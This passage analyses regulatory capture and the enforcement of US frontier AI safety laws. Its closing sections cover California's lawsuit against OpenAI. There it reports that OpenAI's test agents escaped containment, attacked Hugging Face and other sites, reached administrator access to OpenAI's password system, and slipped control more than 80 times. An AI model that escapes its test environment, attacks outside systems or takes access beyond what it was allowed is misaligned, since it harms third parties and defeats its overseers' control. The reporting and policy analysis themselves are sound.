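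Cooling-off periods, which temporarily stop former officials from dealing with their old agency, have much less evidence behind them. The SEC's rule barred Robert Khuzami, its former head of enforcement, for a year from personally appearing before the agency for clients of his new law firm. POGO pointed out that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A longer or broader ban would close that gap, but agencies already find it hard to keep staff. Among bank regulators who started in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary by Lucca and colleagues, warns that restricting moves without other changes could make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff. An employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has an interest in the question,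 co-wrote the summary, but the warning is sensible.

Expertise seems to protect regulators from capture better than a larger staff does. In the banking study, states whose examiners had more experience were less lenient, while the number of examiners per bank made no detectable difference. An AI regulator will have to hire many of its experts from the companies it oversees, and few would come if a long ban kept them from going back.

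## How AI companies and politicians influence enforcement

There has been too little enforcement of AI safety law to tell whether companies have captured the officials responsible for it. California's SB 53 is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. But companies and politicians can affect enforcement before it begins by influencing what the law forbids, how large the penalties are and which government may impose them.

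### Research on capture in AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues mapped the ways companies influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and campaign groups. Experts in 15 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers see as the problem and which solutions they consider. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, and companies' control over information about their own models came up in nine.

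Most of the experts did not think companies had captured AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. They said less about enforcement, but one grantmaker complained that the authorities had let technology companies break some rules for as long as ten years because they did not understand the technology and had too few staff.

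Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and they show what experts believed before any of the current laws took effect. A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news articles about major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The list can help people recognise these techniques, but it can't show how often they work.

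*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety techniques can influence the law. A company that develops tests for dangerous capabilities becomes the authority on testing, and can then persuade lawmakers to rely on voluntary standards. The paper doesn't claim that the tests are ineffective or the companies insincere.

Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks would set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 partly supports that concern. Anthropic published a voluntary framework in 2023, and two years later California made following one's own framework the central duty of its law. This gave the state something to enforce, which is better than a purely voluntary promise, but companies still decide what to promise.

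*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against another theory, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can check. The study covered 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

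Companies were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. About half of their comments did so, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

The study counted citations and did not measure their effect on the final policy. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources in its public comments. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, so companies may also leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

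### What lobbying changed

Evidence that a company asked for a change is much easier to find than evidence that it got one. The table shows the two kinds of evidence separately for four American proposals.

| Proposal | What happened | Evidence that companies caused it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe | Strong: Anthropic asked for this, and the bill's author said the amendments addressed its core concerns |
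| California's SB 53 (2025) | Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 | Suggestive: technology companies had fought similar requirements elsewhere |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | The governor obtained a tenfold cut in maximum penalties and the removal of a ban on releasing some dangerous models | Suggestive: companies lobbied against the bill, but the governor also wanted to match California |
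| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 | None: companies and investors lobbied for it and lost |

The SB 1047 amendment removed an especially useful power, because the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe does little to deter a developer that could not pay the damages. Anthropic had a respectable argument for the change, which Yew and Judge quote. It wrote that the science of testing AI models was so new that lawmakers should not be too prescriptive yet. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, later let the Attorney General penalise a developer for departing from its framework even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic therefore did influence SB 1047, but the change didn't last.

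The changes to the RAISE Act did last. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature reduce them to $1 million and $3 million. In the earlier example of a $500 million gain, a court would have to find about 68 violations under the original penalties and about 670 under the final ones.

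Policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, and companies had worked to move it. That meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. It is harder to show that the companies' efforts caused the change, because Hochul had an independent reason to copy California's law. Two similar laws are easier for companies to follow, and perhaps easier for the states to defend against a hostile federal government.

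### Election spending, jobs and investments

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on American elections, but they disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta has financed its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

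Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Whatever the result of the race, a campaign like this can influence legislators in other states, who now know that sponsoring a bill with serious penalties could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The campaign shows an attempt to influence rules but doesn't prove that any rule changed, and bills that legislators decide not to introduce leave no record.

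The amounts also show that the companies have little to fear from the penalties. Leading the Future's receipts for 2025 were 125 times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

Spending on lobbyists is smaller but steadier. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

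People move in both directions between the companies and the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested developers' models, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from the AI company Scale AI. These moves don't prove that anyone favoured a former or future employer. But these jobs involve private advice and judgment, which makes favouritism harder to detect than in the public court cases the SEC's lawyers fought.

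Officials who shape AI policy may also have a financial interest in it. David Sacks, a technology investor, led White House AI policy in 2025 while keeping a stake in his investment firm. In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Government waivers allowed him to work on AI policy, and he denied any conflict of interest. Sacks pressed hard for the federal government to override state AI laws, which would help many AI companies. He would probably have done so without the investments, since many technology investors hold the same view, but the public has no way to check whether they influenced him.

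### Federal attempts to override state laws

Only state attorneys general can enforce the American frontier safety laws, so a federal ban on state enforcement would end the threat of penalties under them. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from the bill six weeks later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government.

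The administration tried again in November, with a draft executive order and an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if it included the amendment, according to *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Congress left the amendment out of the bill.

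In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court, and New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier AI laws after Trump signed the order.

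The order could still weaken enforcement. An attorney general who sues a developer may have to defend the law against the federal government at the same time, and a developer may delay complying if it thinks a court will strike the law down. If a court has a 40% chance of striking the law down before a penalty becomes final, the expected penalty falls by 40%.

A federal safety law could replace state laws with stronger rules, but its effect on deterrence would depend on who could enforce it. If only a federal agency could sue, a president who opposed regulation could reduce the chance of punishment almost to zero without changing the law. Congress could avoid this by letting states enforce the federal rules, as it did with the law on children's online privacy. The study of bank examiners also suggests that the choice of enforcer matters, because a strict regulator did little good when a lenient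 one could take its place.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the main American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The company leaders who signed were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

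The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against models gaining unintended access to systems. The companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

The accord has no penalties for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, whereas under the Illinois law the state will at least receive a redacted report.

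Existing law might give one of the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with Facebook's privacy promises in 2011, and state attorneys general have similar powers. They could easily pursue a company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to test in court, because almost any company can find an expert to call its controls robust. The commission said the next day that it would examine AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for risks to consumers (Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

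Zuckerberg pitched the idea for the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text, according to the reports Stan describes. The accord replaced no existing rule and left the state laws alone, which weakens the case for calling it capture, even though a company wrote its own rules. It could still influence later laws. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and lawmakers who start from Zuckerberg's draft may never consider penalties, because it contains none. That would be agenda-setting, the channel of influence the experts mentioned most often in 2024.

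### The Defense Department's punishment of Anthropic

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei signed the accord, the same administration had severely punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose. The company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its models.

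Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted it a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Lin thought the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. But an appeals court later upheld the designation, and the department kept moving its classified work to other suppliers.

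Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It had a strong incentive to estimate high, since it needed to show serious harm to win an injunction. But even a loss of $100 million would be 100 times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

The government can therefore hurt a leading AI developer quickly, even one whose models its armed forces use. But it did so in a contract dispute, because the company insisted on limits to how customers used its models. Other developers could reasonably conclude that safety restrictions are risky when they inconvenience the government.

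Punishing companies for other reasons can also weaken the deterrent effect of safety law. A penalty deters a violation only as much as breaking the rule makes punishment more likely. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by breaking a safety rule but would then have a 15% chance of a political sanction costing $5 billion. If obeying the rule removed that risk entirely, breaking it would have an expected cost of $750 million, and the company would obey. But if a company that obeys still has a 10% chance of the same sanction for angering the government in some other way, breaking the rule adds only five percentage points of risk, or $250 million in expected cost. That is less than the gain, so the company breaks the rule.

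### Why some developers ask for regulation

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The month before, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without triggering the law's disclosure rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

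It is plausible that OpenAI is sincere, because the change would close a real gap and would bind OpenAI itself in the same situation that had just embarrassed it. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that some companies genuinely believed in protecting public health and safety.

On a cynical reading, companies want rules that burden their rivals. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest firms, which have the most influence over the text. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as negligence and fraud. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. Thomas Metcalf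 warned in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the industry could capture safety regulation.

The evidence that companies seek regulation to keep competitors out is weaker for frontier safety laws than for regulation in general. SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they don't burden start-ups. One expert told Wei and colleagues that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Ball, who is sceptical of a central AI regulator, also thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

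A more convincing explanation, which a former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues, is that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law. They then avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This fits OpenAI's request quite well, because the company was already rewriting its safety rules after the break-in. The request also defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. As Constantin describes it, the request didn't include higher penalties.

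A company's motives for supporting a rule matter less than what the rule requires. A rule that makes OpenAI monitor its models during training is useful even if OpenAI supports it for selfish reasons. Legislators should be more suspicious when a company supports a rule but opposes the audits or penalties needed to enforce it.

Companies can also use the fear of capture to oppose regulation altogether, a tactic that a post on the forum LessWrong calls *reverse regulatory capture*. This argument is too broad, because it would count against almost every safety regulator, including the FAA.

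Legislators have sometimes defied the AI industry. California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws that parts of the industry opposed, and 99 senators from both parties voted against the ban on state laws. Public opinion gives politicians a reason to resist the industry. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. A Gallup survey in 2025 found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. But few voters will notice whether an attorney general pursues a company over a missing safety test, so public support probably does more to keep the laws in place than to get them enforced.

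### Dependence on AI and the will to punish

The commitment problem is worse if politicians believe that AI will decide the country's military and economic future. On the day of the accord, Trump said "We can't stifle it" and described AI as a race with China that has no second place. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this kind of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules that might slow it down. Abiri thinks removing these rules makes the country less safe, and that AI's security risks call for stronger regulation.

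In the two-step game described at the start, the state lets a violation pass if punishing it would cost $600 million in disruption and lost advantage, but punishes it if the cost is only $100 million. Officials have to estimate that cost, and much of what they know about it comes from the companies. If a developer can persuade them that a penalty would hand the lead to China, it escapes punishment without bribing or hiring anyone, even if the true cost is $100 million. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said in 2024 that companies were already using this argument against regulation.

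Economic dependence on AI investment can also discourage enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in data centres has sped up American economic growth and lifted the stock market. A president who worries about share prices will hesitate to approve a penalty that might frighten investors, especially before an election.

The government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that politicians exaggerate this dependence when it suits them. The government gave up one of the country's best AI suppliers over two contract terms, because it could buy from others. A fine of a few hundred million dollars for skipping safety tests would be much less disruptive. Both the state and the company could probably withstand it, so a government that refused to impose one would be unwilling rather than unable to do so.

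The political will to enforce the rules can change quickly. In October 2026, AI companies were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats, despite their warm welcome at the White House (Gold, 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*). Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a developer that breaks federal law under a friendly administration may be prosecuted under a hostile one.

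## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over how it tests its experimental models. No state had sued a frontier AI developer over such testing before. There were no reports of a ruling by early December, so the state's claims remain accusations.

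### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models running as agents, meaning that they pursued tasks by themselves over many steps. Agents that should have stayed inside a closed test environment reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, some 700 went on to attack the site, and they carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions, or nearly five a minute.

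OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases in the complaint, involving RubyGems (a store of code that other programs use), a German site called DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that holds its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems.

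The table shows how the authorities and OpenAI acted after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August | A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness | Announced a two-week pause in some training on the 18th |
| Early September | Bonta opened a formal investigation | – |
| 20 September | – | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
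| 30 September | Bonta served a subpoena, a legal demand for information | – |
| 1 October | – | Ended the pause |
| October | The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | – |
| 16 November | Bonta sued | Said the suit singled it out |

Bonta sued quickly compared with most corporate cases, about four months after the attack and less than seven weeks after the subpoena. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for about 18 months before it admitted cheating.

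### The state's accusations and OpenAI's answer

California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. The company had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta says that it was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Which of the two it did could matter a good deal in court, because ignoring a warning is much worse than failing to notice it.

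OpenAI removes some safeguards from the models it tests. Some tests require this, because a developer can't learn what a model is capable of if the model refuses every dangerous request. Bonta presents the practice as part of the danger, but for this reason it is less damning than it sounds. Such tests do make containment and monitoring more important, and the state says OpenAI neglected both.

The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, in particular by failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety, a charge he repeated in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

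OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Bonta says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI's public reply does not address most of these points. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that the spokesperson said every major AI lab has identified. The company said that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which the state disputes.

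The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some basis, since Mission Local reports that AI systems from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But on the day Bonta served the subpoena, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company also can't usually defend itself by showing that others did the same thing. At most, OpenAI could argue that containing such models is so hard that a careful developer would also have failed.

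### Why Bonta used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. News reports of the suit also mention only the two older laws.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive people, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on what it said. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can also treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. It could therefore still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case without making a separate claim under that law.

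A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Traditional examples include polluted streams and blocked roads. States have also brought nuisance claims over harmful products, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance case, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage while OpenAI was running them. He would still have to show that the danger affects a considerable number of people and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause.

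SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, so OpenAI was apparently not required to report it. SB 53 also penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks, which is close to what Bonta alleges about monitoring. But the duty to follow a framework concerns catastrophic risks, and OpenAI could argue that its promise about monitoring did not cover an attack like this one.

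OpenAI had already used a similar argument. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The group said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

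The dispute was over a sentence that OpenAI had written and was free to change. Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public case under SB 53 followed.

The Midas Project's complaint looks more important after July, because it concerned safeguards for models that OpenAI uses internally. An early penalty might have made the company tighten those safeguards five months before the attack. But the models were different, and a $1 million penalty might have changed nothing. It would at least have tested the law on a missing safeguard rather than an attack that had already happened.

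### How much OpenAI might have to pay

Bonta is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, or $5,000 per violation if both are liable. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier proposal, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. A court would have to find both defendants liable for 200 violations under the older law to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

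The total therefore depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The table applies the $5,000 figure to four possible counting methods and compares each result with OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. The figure of one million users in the last row is hypothetical.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
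| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 37 minutes |
| Each hostile action | 17,600 | $88 million | 15 hours |
| Each misled user | 1 million | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

California courts have no fixed rule for counting violations. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted individual marketing communications, such as brochures, and found about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, for a total of $344 million, which an appeals court cut to $302 million in 2022. But in a case about misleading price comparisons by the online retailer Overstock, the judge set the penalty by the day, for a total of only $6.8 million.

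The mesh case is the better model for Bonta because his clearest claim is that OpenAI misled people. He would need evidence of how many Californians received its assurances about testing. That would be harder to show than with brochures, which leave a record, because few ChatGPT users have read a technical document about how OpenAI contains its experimental models. Counting every user would also produce an absurd total. Judges must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was and how much the defendant owns, which gives them wide discretion to choose a lower figure.

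A penalty of anywhere from a few million to a few hundred million dollars therefore seems plausible. Even $302 million would be little more than two days of OpenAI's revenue. The court would have to find 400,000 violations to deter the developer in the earlier $500 million example.

Bonta also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI hand over what it gained by breaking the law. This could exceed the penalties, but only if the state can trace the gain to the violations. If a million Californians had each paid $20 a month for six months because of false assurances, OpenAI would have gained $120 million. But it would be very hard to prove that they subscribed because of those assurances. Nobody paid for the experimental models, because OpenAI had not released them.

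### What a court could order OpenAI to do

An injunction might affect OpenAI more than any money it has to pay. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to make the company change its business practices. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI from testing models with strong hacking abilities on computers connected to the internet, require staff to watch all tests of these models, and have an outsider inspect the containment. The judge could also order OpenAI to report every escape to the state within a fixed time, which would close much of the gap in SB 53's reporting rules.

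Such an order could cover research as well as products, which matters because withdrawing a product would not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a California court can directly control how it trains and tests models there.

The penalty for disobeying would again be small. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law faces up to $6,000 per violation, and each day it continues counts as another violation, so a full year would cost about $2.2 million. A judge can also jail people for contempt of court until they comply. Executives would probably fear jail far more than the daily penalty, and jailing them wouldn't interrupt any customer's service.

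The nuisance claim adds a different remedy, abatement, in which the court orders the defendant to remove the danger or pay to have it removed. In a lead paint case, a California judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. An appeals court limited the order to older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, about 19 years after the case began. In his complaint, Bonta objects to other organisations having to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments, so he might ask for a similar fund to check and repair their systems.

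Two problems could limit these orders. First, a judge knows much less than OpenAI about containing an AI agent. A specific rule may be out of date within months, while an order to use "adequate" safeguards would start the same arguments as a vague safety framework. An independent expert who could update the technical requirements would help. Second, courts issue injunctions to prevent future violations, so OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state's best answer is that the company lost control more than 80 times, and that another model gained limited internet access in September, after OpenAI had promised improvements.

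Bonta may have another way to influence OpenAI. In 2025 he allowed the company to restructure after it signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, says the commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state would have a stronger argument than a general complaint about careless testing, because OpenAI made the commitments to Bonta himself.

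### Florida's suit and the federal inquiry

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, over harm to ChatGPT's users rather than the testing of experimental models. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state filed ten claims on 1 June, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored expert warnings and told users that ChatGPT was safe even though it encouraged self-harm and violence.

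The Florida Attorney General also sued Sam Altman personally, accusing him of "reckless and willful conduct". California named only the two OpenAI organisations and left room to add up to 100 unidentified defendants, which is routine in California lawsuits. Florida's approach puts more pressure on the person who makes the decisions, but the state will have to show what Altman himself did, which is difficult in a large company. In California's case, the people responsible for a test may be researchers and security staff several levels below him, and suing them would punish the employees whose candour the state most needs.

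The two suits make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss state enforcement as partisan, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat. More states could also sue. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general who had pressed the company about the July attack. Each state has its own consumer protection law, and a penalty in one does not stop another from suing.

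The FTC demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October but has not accused either of breaking the law. If it found that either company had deceived the public, the first result would probably be a settlement without a fine, like Facebook's in 2011. But the FTC can compel both companies to answer, and their answers would show whether OpenAI's record is really worse than Anthropic's or whether OpenAI counted its failures more carefully.

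### Detection, the gain and follow-through

The victim of the Hugging Face attack discovered it, not a regulator or OpenAI. Outside evaluators, including METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did much of the later research into these incidents, but Mission Local points out that they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access. California's most striking evidence, the figure of more than 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself. California therefore does badly on the first of the four tests set out at the start.

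If OpenAI pays heavy penalties for incidents that it counted and reported, other developers may decide to count less carefully. Bonta could reduce that risk by seeking higher penalties for what OpenAI allegedly misrepresented or withheld than for what it disclosed. The lawsuit should also improve detection, because the state can now demand internal documents and question employees under oath, with a judge to settle disputes. A developer that expected such scrutiny would have more reason to watch its own tests closely.

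The second test is whether the sanction outweighs the gain. OpenAI's gain from the alleged violations was mainly the time and money it saved by testing without better containment. Its 11-day pause in September gives a rough idea of what caution costs. Its third-quarter revenue and adjusted operating loss imply costs of about $21 billion, or $227 million a day. If a tenth of that normally went on the work it stopped, the pause cost about $250 million. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI may have used the same chips for something else.

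If the violation saved OpenAI $250 million, a penalty of $88 million would leave it well ahead. A penalty as large as Johnson & Johnson's would slightly exceed the savings, but the expected penalty would exceed them only if OpenAI had been certain of being caught. An injunction could take away much of the future advantage by making OpenAI do the work it had tried to avoid.

California has done better so far on the third test, carrying out the threat. Bonta sued one of the most valuable companies in his state while the president was warning against stifling AI. This is evidence that California is not too attached to its AI industry to enforce the law. But filing a suit is easier than seeing it through. The mesh case took about seven years from complaint to final judgment, and OpenAI can afford to fight for as long as Johnson & Johnson did. If the state settles for a modest payment and a promise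 to follow existing policies, other developers will learn mostly from the settlement.

### Why OpenAI changed before the suit

OpenAI changed its safety practices considerably between July and November. Besides the two pauses, it now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written, evidence-based safety argument and a review before staff can use a research model, and again before release. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, but they are specific enough for an outsider to check.

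The dates suggest that legal pressure wasn't the main cause of the changes OpenAI made before California sued, though the prospect of a lawsuit might have contributed. OpenAI announced its August pause before Bonta opened his formal investigation. The September pause began ten days before the subpoena and ended the day after it. OpenAI said it paused in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. A company acting mainly to impress a prosecutor would probably have waited longer before restarting.

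SB 53's penalties explain the September pause even less. On the rough estimate above, the pause cost 250 times the maximum penalty for one violation. It also gave competitors 11 days to advance. If METR's trend held, the best models' time horizons would have grown by about 7% in that time.

Publicity is a better explanation. Companies that run OpenAI's agents on their own networks had reason to worry about agents that break into networks. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Bad publicity probably worked partly through employees with the power to make demands, as in the study of workplace safety.

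OpenAI's own judgement probably mattered too. Its agents had reached the system that holds the company's passwords, so better containment protected OpenAI's secrets as well as other people's computers. The company therefore had more reason to improve safety voluntarily than if the danger had fallen entirely on outsiders.

Legal pressure may still have had some effect. Several states had demanded answers by August, and on 11 September, nine days before the second pause, a European Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the power to recall models. Anthropic is a partial comparison, since its models had also entered other organisations' systems. It gave METR much greater access in October although no state had sued it. But Anthropic knew that Bonta was watching, so its decision isn't evidence of what a developer would do without any legal threat.

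The threat probably had a clearer effect on what OpenAI told the state. The company published a long technical report on the July attack and let outsiders investigate it. But if Bonta's account is right, it then answered his subpoenas mainly with redacted letters and documents that were already public. Lawyers advise clients to disclose little when they expect a lawsuit, because any detail could be used to allege another violation.
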